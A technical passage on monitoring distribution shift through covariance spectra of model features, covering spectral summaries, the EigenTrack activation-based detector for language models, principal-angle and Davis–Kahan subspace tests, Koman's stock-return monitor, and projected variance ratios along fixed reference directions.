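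The condition number depends on two eigenvalues, and the smaller one is usually the hardest to estimate. In the table, the condition number rises tenfold although the batch has lost only 6% of its total variance. If a batch has more features than samples, its smallest eigenvalue is zero and the condition number is infinite. Janiak and colleagues avoid this by using the smallest nonzero eigenvalue or by regularizing the matrix first. The slope is less sensitive to any one eigenvalue because it uses all of them. But on a logarithmic scale, small eigenvalues count as much as large ones, so with hundreds of features the slope mostly describes the small eigenvalues.

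### Summaries that ignore overall scale

When every variance grows by half, as in batch A, only total variance changes. The common factor cancels in the ratios and the entropy. It adds the same constant to the logarithm of every variance, which raises the fitted line without changing its slope. These summaries therefore miss the shift, which uniformly noisier sensors might produce.

Koman proves that multiplying all the data in a window by a common factor does not change the largest eigenvalue's share, the absorption ratio or the entropy. This can be an advantage in finance, since it separates a change in how assets move together from a general rise in volatility. An operator watching for faulty sensors would usually want to know about both kinds of change.

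Scale-free summaries are also less affected by heavy tails, meaning that extreme inputs are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Koman considers elliptical distributions, in which an extreme input tends to be extreme in all features at once. A number κ measures how heavy the tails are, with κ = 0 for Gaussian data. From Koman's variance formula, the relative standard error of the total variance estimated from n samples is about

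$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\mathrm{PR}} + \kappa\right)} .$$

For 100 Gaussian features of equal variance and 400 samples, the relative standard error of the total variance is 0.7%, so a 3% rise would be easy to detect. With κ = 2, the value for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the error is about 7%. The standard errors of the scale-free summaries grow only by a factor of √(1 + κ), or about 1.7. SwinV2-B's features probably behave more like the t distribution, because their lengths vary so much between images.

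Koman ran simulations with 115 variables and 252 samples. With κ = 2, 95% intervals that ignored the tails contained the true total variance 27% of the time and the true share of the largest eigenvalue 67% of the time. Estimating κ from the data and correcting for it raised these figures to 98% and 96%. The correction worked much less well for skewed data, which are not elliptical.

Total variance is worth tracking alongside one or two scale-free summaries. If only the total rises, variance has probably grown by about the same proportion in every direction. If the total stays level while the participation ratio falls, variance has shifted from some directions to others.

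### What a small batch does to the summaries

The bias in the eigenvalues carries over to every summary except total variance. For Gaussian data, sampling error adds about T²/n to the sum of squared eigenvalues, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{batch}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{n} .$$

A smaller sample gives a lower participation ratio even when the distribution hasn't changed. With 100 features of equal variance, the ratio is about 99 for a reference of 10,000 samples and about 80 for a batch of 400, a drop that could be mistaken for the loss of a fifth of the directions. The effect is small if a few directions dominate. When the true ratio is 5, a batch of 400 gives 4.94.

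Shrinkage can make the bias worse. In simulations with 115 variables and 252 samples, Koman found that the raw covariance overstated the share of the top two eigenvalues by about 5%, while a nonlinear shrinkage method understated it by about 13%. Koman removed nearly all of the bias by instead inverting the formula for how much sampling inflates a large eigenvalue and returning the excess to the rest of the spectrum.

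Entropy did worst. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time with 30 variables and never with 115, even for Gaussian data. A monitor can still use entropy if it compares each batch with unshifted batches of the same size, which have the same bias, rather than with a much larger reference.

### Several meanings of "effective rank"

Published values of "effective rank" are often not comparable, because authors use the name for different summaries. Janiak and colleagues use it for the trace-to-top ratio, and *Differential Functionalism* uses it for the participation ratio. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, use it for the exponential of the spectral entropy. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) mainly uses the number of leading directions needed to reach a chosen fraction of the total.

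For the reference spectrum 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, these definitions give 2.0, 3.0, 3.7 and 4. The last value uses a variance fraction of 90% and drops to 3 at 85%. The term "stable rank" is also ambiguous. For a matrix of centered data, it equals the trace of the covariance divided by its largest eigenvalue. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies it to the covariance matrix itself, which squares the eigenvalues before taking the ratio and gives 1.3 in the example. A monitor's documentation should state the formula it uses.

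Before deployment, the effective rank of the reference can indicate whether a model's features retain the information needed to detect a shift. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers with 2,048 features on eight image collections, each from a single domain such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. For six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, and 64 directions held over 88% of the variance. The networks had kept the information that separates the classes and suppressed most of the rest, including information that would help identify images from another domain.

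Yang and colleagues then added a training signal from DINOv2, a model pretrained on many kinds of images. Effective rank rose in 39 of 40 training runs, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, three distance-based single-input detectors accepted 11 to 13 percentage points fewer images from other domains. The extra training changed more than the rank, so these results do not prove that low rank caused the earlier failures. Still, a very low effective rank is a good reason to add an earlier layer to the monitor.

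### Spectra of familiar and unfamiliar images

Janiak and colleagues measured relative eigenvalue shifts for pretrained image models from families including CLIP, EVA-02, BEiT v2 and plain vision transformers. They computed the spectra of the global covariance and its within-class and between-class parts on ImageNet's training images, its validation images and unfamiliar images. They plot the shifts as curves and describe the findings only in words.

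Unfamiliar images produced larger shifts in models trained on small datasets than in models pretrained on large ones. Fine-tuning generally left the shifts small. Janiak and colleagues regard small shifts as a sign of robust features that generalize well.

A small shift in the spectrum is a weak signal for a monitor. A model pretrained on a large dataset may produce similar covariance spectra for familiar and unfamiliar images, whether or not it classifies the unfamiliar ones correctly. If the finding holds generally, comparing eigenvalues will work least well on the large pretrained models that many operators now use.

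Sample size may also account for part of the shifts. NINCO, one of the collections of unfamiliar images, has only 5,879 images. For 768 features of equal variance, chance would spread the eigenvalues of a sample that small from 0.41 to 1.85. The range would differ for real features, whose variances are unequal, but a fair comparison still needs an equally small sample of familiar images. NINCO also contains fewer classes than ImageNet, which can change the spectrum by itself.

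The same study offers some evidence that the shape of the spectrum matters for detection. Janiak and colleagues multiplied the slope of the within-class log spectrum by an estimate of the number of directions in which the data vary around each point. Across models, this product had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the performance of the standard Mahalanobis score, and of 0.72 and 0.74 with that of two variants. Because they computed the product from familiar images alone, it can help an operator choose a model or layer, but the result does not show that a change in the slope over time would reveal a shift.

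### EigenTrack: summaries of language-model activations

EigenTrack, the detector by Ettori and colleagues, uses summaries of the spectrum to classify a language model's answers while the model is still writing them. It works as follows:

1. For each new token, join the activations of several layers into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors of the most recent tokens, typically 25 to 50, and compute the eigenvalues of their covariance without subtracting the mean.
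3. Reduce the eigenvalues to 22 summaries, including the sum of the five largest, the ratios between neighboring eigenvalues, the entropy and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law.
4. Pass the summaries to a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier windows and outputs the probability that the answer is anomalous.

The design compares successive windows within one answer and has no stored reference covariance. The recurrent network stores what it learned about normal answers in its weights.

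Ettori and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar inputs, using general questions from WebQuestions as the familiar data and legal questions from Eurlex as the unfamiliar data. They tried seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. With a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the best of three recurrent designs, the AUROC ranged from 0.855 for the smallest LLaMa model to 0.958 for LLaVa-7B, which also processes images.

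For the three LLaMa models, they also report four simpler scores that need no examples of unfamiliar questions:

| Model | EigenTrack | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-1B | 0.855 | 0.832 (energy score) |
| LLaMa-3B | 0.892 | 0.877 (cosine distance) |
| LLaMa-7B | 0.924 | 0.921 (ODIN) |

EigenTrack's advantage shrinks as the models get larger and almost disappears on the 7B model. The comparison also favors EigenTrack, because its classifier was trained on labeled examples of both familiar and legal questions. Operators usually have no labeled examples of a coming shift, and if they did, they could train many kinds of classifier to detect it.

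Much of the performance depends on the type of recurrent network. On Qwen-1.8B, the same 22 summaries gave 0.762 with a plain recurrent network and 0.872 with a GRU. No small set of summaries was enough. With only three, GRUs reached 0.79 to 0.83 for the best choice and 0.67 to 0.76 for the worst. The most useful sets combined the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them.

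The explanation for why the summaries work is less convincing than the scores. Ettori and colleagues expect a failing model's activations to lose structure and become more like noise. On LLaMa-3B, fabricated answers had higher entropy, as this predicts, but they also had larger leading eigenvalues, which they interpret as variance concentrating in a few directions. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) treats a larger sum of the five leading eigenvalues as a sign of structured activations, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts for a fabricated answer.

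The two observations are compatible if the total variance also rose, because the summary is a sum and not a share of the total. If the largest eigenvalue goes from 8 out of a total of 16 to 12 out of 32, it grows by half while its share falls from 50% to 37.5%. Dividing by the total would show whether this happened.

The comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur law also rests on doubtful assumptions. Ettori and colleagues argue that layer normalization makes activations roughly mean-zero and only weakly correlated. But layer normalization subtracts the average over one token's features, whereas centering a covariance means subtracting each feature's average over the tokens. The LLaMa models use a variant that subtracts no average. The first eigenvalue may therefore largely reflect the mean activation. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that the mean direction dominated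 the spectrum of its embeddings when they were not centered.

The law also assumes independent samples, but successive tokens are dependent. Ettori describes normal activations as highly correlated, but elsewhere models them as nearly independent noise. These problems do not invalidate the AUROC, because a classifier needs only summaries that differ between the two kinds of question. But they make it unsafe, without labeled examples, to treat closeness to the Marchenko–Pastur law as a sign of failure.

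The main limitation is that the evaluation uses a single pair of datasets. Legal questions differ from general ones in vocabulary, length and style, and the classifier may have learned any of these differences. Ettori (2026) lists the scope of the evaluation as a limitation in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*. It would be more informative to train the classifier on legal questions, set the alarm threshold using only familiar questions, and then test it on medical questions or another language.

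## Comparing principal directions: angles between subspaces and the eigengap

Comparing eigenvalues cannot detect the shift in batches B and C from the first section, which differ from the reference only in their principal directions. Measuring the angle between the first eigenvectors of the batch and the reference is enough with two features, but matching eigenvectors one by one can be badly misleading with hundreds.

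### Why eigenvectors cannot be matched one by one

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and software may return either. Two identical directions can therefore look like opposites. Taking the absolute value of the dot product of the two unit eigenvectors fixes this and gives the cosine of the angle between the two lines.

A change of order is harder to handle. Suppose the reference has variances of 4.1, 4.0 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, and the batch has variances of 4.0, 4.1 and 1 along the same directions. Sorting by variance pairs the first reference direction with the second batch direction, and the second reference direction with the first batch direction. The directions in each of these pairs are 90 degrees apart, although no variance has changed by more than 2.5%.

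If the first two variances are exactly equal, every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors has the same variance, so any two perpendicular vectors in that plane are eigenvectors. Estimated eigenvalues almost never tie, so the software still returns a definite pair, but chance determines which one. *The Joint Density of Top k Eigenvectors and Principal Subspace Inference* (Shimizu and Wang, 2026) analyzes a model with two equal large variances and two equal small ones. No data could identify the individual directions in this model, but the plane of the two large variances is well defined.

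In both examples, the eigenvectors move within a plane that stays the same. The usual solution is to compare the subspaces spanned by the top K directions. *Hypothesis testing for eigenspaces of covariance matrix* (2020) recommends this for the same reason.

### Principal angles and the projector distance

Two K-dimensional subspaces have K principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U_0$ are the top K reference directions and the columns of $U_1$ are the top K batch directions, then the singular values of $U_0^\top U_1$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$.

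A single number is often more convenient. The projector $P = UU^\top$ is the matrix that moves every point to the nearest point in the subspace, and it doesn't depend on the signs or order of the columns of U. The projector distance is

$$D = \lVert P_1 - P_0 \rVert_F = \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \sin\Theta \rVert_F = \sqrt{2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sin^2\theta_k}\,.$$

The identity follows from expanding the square. Each projector contributes K, and the cross term subtracts twice the sum of the squared cosines, which leaves twice the sum of the squared sines. The distance ranges from 0 for identical subspaces to $\sqrt{2K}$ for perpendicular ones.

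With K = 1, batch B has an angle of 90 degrees and a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, the maximum. Batch C has an angle of 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5, so its distance is 0.71. Batch A has an angle and distance of zero. With K = 2, the distance would be zero for all three batches, because two directions span the whole plane. In general, D does not change under any rotation within the top K directions or within the remaining ones.

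D also combines all the angles into one sum. With K = 10, the squared sines add up to 1 if one direction leaves the reference subspace completely while nine stay, or if all ten tilt by about 18 degrees. The largest angle distinguishes these cases because it is 90 degrees in the first and about 18 in the second. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) uses the sine of the largest angle to track how subspaces of a language model's internal states change. Recording both D and the largest angle takes almost no extra computation.

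### The eigengap and the Davis–Kahan bound

An estimated direction differs from the true one even if the data distribution hasn't changed. This error tends to be larger when the eigengap, the difference between two neighboring eigenvalues, is small. A few unusual samples hardly affect the long axis of a data cloud that is much longer in one direction than in any other, but if the cloud is nearly round, they can turn the axis in any direction.

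The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 puts a limit on the turn, proportional to the estimation error divided by the eigengap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes this as a signal-to-noise ratio, with the gap as the signal. The original version mixes true and estimated eigenvalues in the gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved one that needs only the true eigenvalues. For the top K directions it gives

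$$\lVert \sin\Theta \rVert_F \le \frac{2\sqrt{K}\,\eta}{\lambda_K - \lambda_{K+1}},$$

where η is the largest error that the estimated covariance makes in the variance along any direction.

When K = 1, η = 0.2 and the true eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the sine is at most 2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.13, so the estimated direction is within about 8 degrees of the true one. If the eigenvalues are instead 1.1 and 1.0, the bound is 2 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 4, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

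No theorem could give a useful bound in the second case, because an error that lowers the first variance by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 makes them 1.04 and 1.06, which turns the first principal direction by 90 degrees. In the first case, the bound is about twice as large as it needs to be, since with two features an error of 0.2 can turn the direction by at most 3.8 degrees. Yu and colleagues give a similar example in which their bound is exactly twice the sine of the true angle.

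### How far directions turn by chance

The bound describes the worst case, while an operator mainly needs to know what a normal batch looks like. For one strong direction among many equal ones, there is a formula, which Koman uses to study shrinkage. Let the strong direction have variance ℓ and all the others variance 1, and let c again be the number of features per sample. For large matrices with ℓ above 1 + √c, the angle θ between the true direction and the estimated one satisfies

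$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1 - c/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + c/(\ell-1)} .$$

With 100 features, this gives the following angles for batches in which nothing has changed:

| True variance of the strong direction | 400 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90° | 45° | 14° |
| 2 | 39° | 25° | 8° |
| 5 | 16° | 10° | 3° |
| 20 | 7° | 4° | 1° |

So no particular angle is suspicious in general. A turn of 20 degrees in a batch of 400 would be strong evidence of a shift if the top variance were 20, but smaller than the normal error if it were 2.

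### Koman's monitor: a guaranteed band

Koman developed a monitor for financial returns based on the projector distance. Each day, it estimates the covariance of a set of stocks from the most recent window of returns, then measures how far the top-K subspace has moved since the previous window. With 252-day windows, successive windows share 251 days.

The first version of the monitor uses the Davis–Kahan bound. For each window, the projector error is at most

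$$T = \min\left(\frac{2\sqrt{2K}\,\eta}{\lambda_K - \lambda_{K+1}},\ \sqrt{2K}\right),$$

and the band is the sum of the two windows' values of T, again capped at √(2K). If the observed movement exceeds the band, the true subspace must have moved, whatever the distribution of the data.

With eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and an error of 0.2 in each window, T is 0.19 and the band is 0.38, equivalent to a turn of about 15 degrees. Batch C, with a distance of 0.71, would exceed it. If the error in each window were 0.8, the sum would be 1.51, so the cap would reduce the band to 1.41, the largest possible distance, and no batch could exceed it. This happens whenever the error in both windows is at least a quarter of the eigengap.

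That condition is common. Koman simulated 115 variables with windows of 252 samples, where the largest possible distance was 2. The average band was between 52 and 125 before capping, depending on the setting, and 2.00 in every setting after it. The observed movement averaged 0.64 to 0.73, and the monitor never raised an alarm, either in calm periods or after a simulated break. Halving the band produced alarms on 11% to 16% of dates, but they were no more frequent after the break than before it.

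On real data, neither the true eigengap nor the error η is known. Subtracting 2η from the observed gap gives a lower limit for the true one. Koman substitutes the difference between the shrunk and raw covariances for η. That difference doesn't measure the distance to the true covariance, so exceeding the band no longer proves that the subspace moved. The band is still useful for checking whether the data determine the top subspace. If it is at its cap, the bound doesn't guarantee that they do.

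### A calibrated test

A usable test needs the distribution of D when nothing has changed. Koman derives an approximation for Gaussian data. If each window has M samples, of which s are new since the previous window, the average squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,D^2 \approx \frac{4s}{M^2} \sum_{i \le K < j} \frac{\lambda_i \lambda_j}{(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^2} .$$

Each term pairs a direction inside the top K with one outside it, and becomes large when their eigenvalues are close. Samples that both windows share cancel out, so only s appears in the numerator. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of many simulated draws from the same approximation. Common forms of shrinkage do not change the eigenvectors, so they do not affect the test.

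The approximation is good when the windows overlap almost entirely or not at all. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.5% when 8% of the window was new and 5.2% for separate windows, but about 10% when a quarter of the window was new. For such cases, Koman recommends a parametric bootstrap:

1. Estimate the covariance from the current window.
2. Draw artificial Gaussian data with that covariance, and split them into two windows with the same overlap as the real ones.
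3. Estimate the covariance of each artificial window by the usual method, and compute D.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of D as the threshold.

The bootstrap took between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds per date, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the approximation.

The main simulation used 50 variables, windows of 126 samples and K = 2. In the runs below, the second window came entirely after the change. The last column gives results for a test that compares the two covariance matrices entry by entry, with a bootstrap threshold.

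| Change | Alarms, approximation | Alarms, bootstrap | Alarms, whole covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| First direction turns 11° | 1% | 5% | not reported |
| First direction turns 34° | 57% | 66% | 84% |
| First direction turns 57° | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| All variances × 1.5 | 3% | 2% | 7% |

These results are for a wide eigengap. When the eigengap was narrow, the detection rate for a 57-degree rotation fell to 71% with the approximation and 80% with the bootstrap. Both subspace tests were correctly insensitive to the change of scale, which does not rotate the principal directions.

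The whole-covariance test was better at detecting rotations, because it responds to any change in the matrix. It should also have responded to the change of scale, but it didn't, probably because the bootstrap simulates data from the latest window, so the larger variances raised the threshold as well. A monitor with a fixed reference can avoid this by simulating from the reference covariance.

Heavy tails caused more trouble. For data from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the subspace tests raised false alarms 35% to 40% of the time, and the whole-covariance test 73% of the time. Multiplying the subspace thresholds by √(1 + κ), where κ is the measure of heavy tails from the previous section, reduced their false alarms to between 6% and 10%, but also reduced detection of a 57-degree turn to between 15% and 19%. A bootstrap that drew its artificial data from a fitted t distribution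 raised false alarms 8% of the time and detected the turn 50% of the time.

### The smallest detectable rotation

Koman also estimates how large a turn must be for the test to detect it half the time. If n samples in the latest window come from after the change, this angle satisfies

$$\sin^2(2\theta_{50}) = \frac{8\,(q_{95} - q_{50})}{n},$$

where q₉₅ and q₅₀ are the 95th percentile and the median of D² without a change, rescaled so that they do not depend on n. For small angles, halving the detectable turn takes four times as many samples. If the right-hand side exceeds 1, the test detects no turn of any size even half the time.

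In the simulation above, the formula gives 23 degrees for a full window of 126 new samples, which is somewhat optimistic because a real monitor has to estimate the eigenvalues. When the test used the true eigenvalues, detection rose from 3% at 11 degrees to 90% at 34 degrees. With estimated eigenvalues, it detected only 57% of 34-degree turns. The formula also implies that detecting any turn half the time requires at least 68 to 77 new samples. When only 31 of the 126 samples were new, the approximation detected a 23-degree turn 11% of the time and the bootstrap detected it 3% of the time.

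This happens because a window that spans the change mixes old and new data. Suppose three quarters of a window come from the example reference and one quarter from batch B. Its variances are 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75, and the covariance is still zero. The first principal direction hasn't moved, although a quarter of the data has turned by 90 degrees. If that quarter comes from batch C instead, the direction moves by 7 degrees, and no turn of a quarter of the data would move it by more than 10.

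The eigenvalues do change in the mixture with batch B, from 4 and 1 to 3.25 and 1.75. Comparing eigenvalues can therefore reveal a rotation while the window contains both old and new data, even though it misses the same rotation once the window contains only new data.

Koman also ran the monitor on daily returns of 115 large American stocks. The approximation, corrected for heavy tails, raised alarms on 2.7% of days in the calm years from 2017 to 2019 and on 21.7% of days around the COVID-19 crash of 2020. Nobody knows on which days the true subspace moved, so we cannot tell how many of these alarms were correct.

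### Using a fixed reference

A deployed model's monitor usually compares each batch with one fixed reference and not with the previous batch. The two then share no samples, so their errors add up. If the reference has n₀ samples and the batch has n₁, Koman's approximation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,D^2 \approx 2\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right) \sum_{i \le K < j} \frac{\lambda_i \lambda_j}{(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^2} .$$

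For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the sum is 4/9. With a reference of 10,000 samples and a batch of 400, the typical distance is 0.048, which corresponds to a turn of about 2 degrees, so a 30-degree turn would be unmistakable.

A fixed reference is also better for detecting slow changes. If the first direction turns by 1 degree per window, successive windows always differ by 1 degree, which is hard to distinguish from noise, but the angle from a fixed reference reaches 30 degrees after 30 windows. A sudden change also remains visible against a fixed reference, whereas a comparison of successive windows returns to normal once both contain only new data. However, any error in the reference directions affects every comparison, so a poor reference can cause a long run of false alarms.

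Shimizu and Wang study the case in which the reference subspace is known exactly. Their statistic is the batch size times D². For four-feature Gaussian data with two equal large variances and two equal small ones, they derive the statistic's exact distribution, which depends only on the batch size and the ratio of the variances. To set a threshold, the operator must either know that ratio in advance or use the highest threshold over a plausible range of ratios. In their simulations, two changes with the same D but different angles were not always equally easy to detect.

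They used the exact result to check another bootstrap, which reweights the observed samples at random. With a ratio of 4, its thresholds should have given a false-alarm rate of 5%. The typical rate was 4.8% with 7 samples but 0.9% with 40. A low false-alarm rate doesn't prove good calibration, because a threshold that is too high causes missed shifts.

None of these results covers a network with 768 features and batches of 400. Koman's approximation assumes many more samples than features. As with eigenvalues, setting the threshold from held-out normal batches of the planned size is safer. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) also sets thresholds by resampling, with a correction for repeated testing.

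Another approach avoids estimating the batch's directions. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) assumes that the data consist of a few strong directions plus equal noise in all the others. The method removes the original strong directions from each input, which leaves only noise as long as those directions stay the same. If they switch, the remainder has extra variance.

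### Choosing K

The simplest rule is to choose the K with the widest eigengap after it, up to some maximum. For the spectrum 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the gaps are 4, 2, 1 and 0, so K = 1. Koman proves that estimation error cannot change this choice if the widest gap exceeds the next widest by more than 4η. Here the difference is 2, so errors below 0.5 cannot change the choice. The rule finds the subspace that is easiest to estimate, but its dimension may not equal the number of real factors behind the data.

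Large eigenvalues also have large errors, so the widest gap is not always the best. For eigenvalues of 30, 20, 12 and 3, the gaps are 10, 8 and 9, so choosing the widest gap gives K = 1. But the sum in Koman's formula is 7.2 for K = 1 and 0.8 for K = 3, so the distance for unchanged batches would be about three times as large with K = 1 as with K = 3. K = 3 is therefore the better choice, unless rotations among the top three directions matter. If the data have no clear gap, subspace angles are a poor monitor.

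The operator should choose K once, from the reference, and use it for every batch. Otherwise, a change in K looks like a rotation. The distance between subspaces with a and b dimensions is at least √|a − b|, even if one contains the other, so changing from K = 2 to K = 3 gives a distance of at least 1 even if no direction has turned.

The monitor should still compute the best K for each batch and, if it differs from the reference value, log a separate event with the date, both values of K, and the eigenvalues on either side of each gap. In Koman's stock data, such events occurred on 0.5% of all days but on 5.4% of days around the 2020 crash. In that period, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, usually 80% of the largest, fell to about 2% of it.

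When the gap between the first two eigenvalues closes, the angle is no longer informative, even though the change may be large. Suppose the variance along the first reference direction falls from 4 to 1.05 while the variance along the second stays at 1. The batch now varies almost equally in both directions, so chance largely determines its first principal direction. The drop of almost three quarters in variance along the first reference direction is still easy to measure.

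## Measuring variance along the training-time directions

To measure such a drop, the monitor keeps the reference directions fixed and computes how much each new batch varies along them. If $v_i$ is the i-th principal direction of the reference and $\lambda_i$ is the reference variance along it, the projected variance ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{v_i^\top S_1 v_i}{\lambda_i} .$$

A ratio of 1 means the variance along that direction has not changed. When the variance along the first reference direction falls from 4 to 1.05, as in the last example, the ratio is 0.26.

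For batch A, both ratios are 1.5. Batch B has variances of 1 and 4 along directions whose normal variances are 4 and 1, so its ratios are 0.25 and 4. Batch C has variances of 3.25 and 1.75 along the same directions, so its ratios are 3.25/4 ≈ 0.81 and 1.75/1 = 1.75. The ratios detect all three batches, while comparing sorted eigenvalues detected only A and comparing principal directions detected only B and C.

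The ratios also identify the direction that changed. In the earlier example, the sorted eigenvalues wrongly suggested a 25% gain along the first direction, but the ratios are 0.25 along the first direction and 5 along the second.

To compute each ratio, the monitor takes the dot product of each centered input with $v_i$, computes the variance of these values over the batch, and divides it by $\lambda_i$. This doesn't require the whole batch covariance, and it works even if the batch has fewer samples than features.

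### The advantage of a direction fixed in advance

For Gaussian data, the variance of n samples along a direction chosen beforehand has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, regardless of the number of features. With 400 samples, the standard error is 7.1%. The 40% rise in variance that was too small to stand out in the spectrum of 100 equal-variance features is therefore 5.6 standard errors.

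Monitoring all 100 directions reduces this advantage somewhat. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the limit for each direction has to be about 3.5 standard errors, or roughly 25%. A 40% rise will still usually exceed that limit. Heavy tails reduce the advantage more. For the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the standard error doubles to 14%, so a 40% rise is less than three standard errors.

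To show up clearly in the ratios, the change also has to lie roughly along a stored direction. If all 100 features have variance 1 and the variance rises by 40% along a direction at equal angles to all the stored ones, each ratio rises by only 0.4%. The ratios also ignore covariances between the stored directions. Suppose a batch has the usual variances of 4 and 1 along the two reference directions, but its coordinates along them now have a covariance of 1. Both ratios are still 1, although the coordinates were previously uncorrelated and now have a correlation of 0.5. The relative covariance, described in the next section, includes these covariances.

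A small reference set causes a different problem. With 100 equal-variance features and 1,000 reference samples, chance spreads the reference eigenvalues so widely that ordinary batches would have a ratio of about 0.6 along the first direction and 2.1 along the last. Dividing by the normal variance along each stored direction, measured on held-out data, rather than by the eigenvalue fixes this. With 2,000 held-out samples, the error in each denominator is about 3%.

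### The case for low-variance directions

PCA users normally keep the directions of highest variance and discard the rest. Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014), in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, argued for keeping the directions of lowest variance when looking for changes. They had in mind changes whose cause is unrelated to the structure of the data, such as a broken sensor that outputs random noise, or one signal leaking into another. If a fault adds noise of variance 0.1 in every direction to data with variances of 10 and 0.1, it raises the first variance by only 1% but doubles the second.

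Their theoretical argument concerns Gaussian data with two principal directions. Along each direction, they compare the distributions before and after the change by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger the less the two overlap. If only the variance changes, the distance depends only on the ratio r:

$$D_B = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{2\sqrt{r}} .$$

It is zero when r = 1, and halving a variance counts as much as doubling it. Three propositions follow, one for each type of change.

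If the mean shifts, the distance along a direction is the squared shift along it divided by eight times the variance, so the same shift produces a larger distance where the variance is small. When the mean is equally likely to shift in any direction, the distance is usually larger along the low-variance direction. For the example reference, with variances 4 and 1, this happens in about 70% of cases.

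According to the proposition, when the data rotate, the variance along the low-variance direction always changes by a larger factor than the variance along the high-variance direction. In batch C, these factors are 1.75 and 1.23, respectively. The proof does not account for the exception in batch B, where a rotation of exactly 90 degrees changes both variances by a factor of 4.

For a change in variance, Kuncheva and Faithfull add the same amount to both standard deviations. Raising them from 2 and 1 to 2.5 and 1.5 multiplies the variances by 1.56 and 2.25, so the low-variance direction again reacts more. The argument is nearly circular, because adding the same amount to two numbers always increases the smaller one by a larger proportion.

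Tveten (2019) made this objection in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* and instead studied what happens along the principal directions when the original features change. The table applies Tveten's formulas to two features, each with variance 1, and correlation 0.5 between them. The variances along their principal directions are 1.5 and 0.5.

| Change in the features | Ratio, high-variance direction | Ratio, low-variance direction | Reacts more |
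|---|---|---|---|
| Both variances double | 2.00 | 2.00 | Neither |
| One variance quadruples | 2.33 | 3.00 | Low |
| One variance falls to a quarter | 0.58 | 0.75 | High |
| The correlation falls to 0 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Low |

Tveten proves that this pattern also holds for other correlations, except that when the correlation is above about 0.87, a large fall in one variance affects the low-variance direction more. An operator who watches only low-variance directions may therefore be slow to notice a sensor that is losing its variation. In simulations with 20 and 100 features, the low-variance directions were the most sensitive on average, but results varied widely from one change to another.

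### The 35-dataset experiment

Kuncheva and Faithfull tested their idea on 35 datasets with 4 to 60 features. They computed the principal directions of a 50-row reference window and discarded the leading ones that together accounted for a chosen share of the variance. They compared this reference with other 50-row windows, some intact and some with a simulated fault. One fault shuffled the values of randomly chosen features among the rows, as if sensors were returning random readings within their usual range. The other swapped columns, as if signals had leaked into one another.

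Discarding the directions that held the top 90% or 95% of the variance gave a significantly better AUROC than using the raw features. With 95% discarded, the change score also followed a classifier's accuracy more closely. The improvement was significant on 26 of the 35 datasets when values were shuffled and on 32 when columns were swapped.

Keeping all the principal directions did significantly worse than using the raw features. This is odd, because keeping them all only rotates the data, which preserves every distance. Kuncheva and Faithfull suspect that the clustering step in their change score caused this result, so part of the measured differences may come from the score rather than the choice of directions.

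The choice of faults also favored the hypothesis. Shuffling a feature's values leaves its mean and variance unchanged but destroys its correlation with the other features. This resembles the last row of the table above, where variance changes far more along the low-variance direction. The experiment is good evidence that the hypothesis holds for faults of that kind, but weaker evidence that it holds for changes such as new lighting or a different group of patients.

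### Tailoring the choice to expected changes

Since the best directions depend on the change, Tveten and Glad (2019), in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections*, let the operator specify which changes to look for. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the correlation matrix of the reference data and its principal directions.
2. Simulate thousands of changes of the expected kinds. They may affect means, variances or correlations, and a few features or many.
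3. For each simulated change, find the direction along which the distribution changes most.
4. Keep the directions that win most often, until together they account for a chosen share of the simulated changes, such as 99%.

The procedure requires only a guess at what real shifts might look like, not examples of them. The monitor then tracks the mean and variance along the chosen directions.

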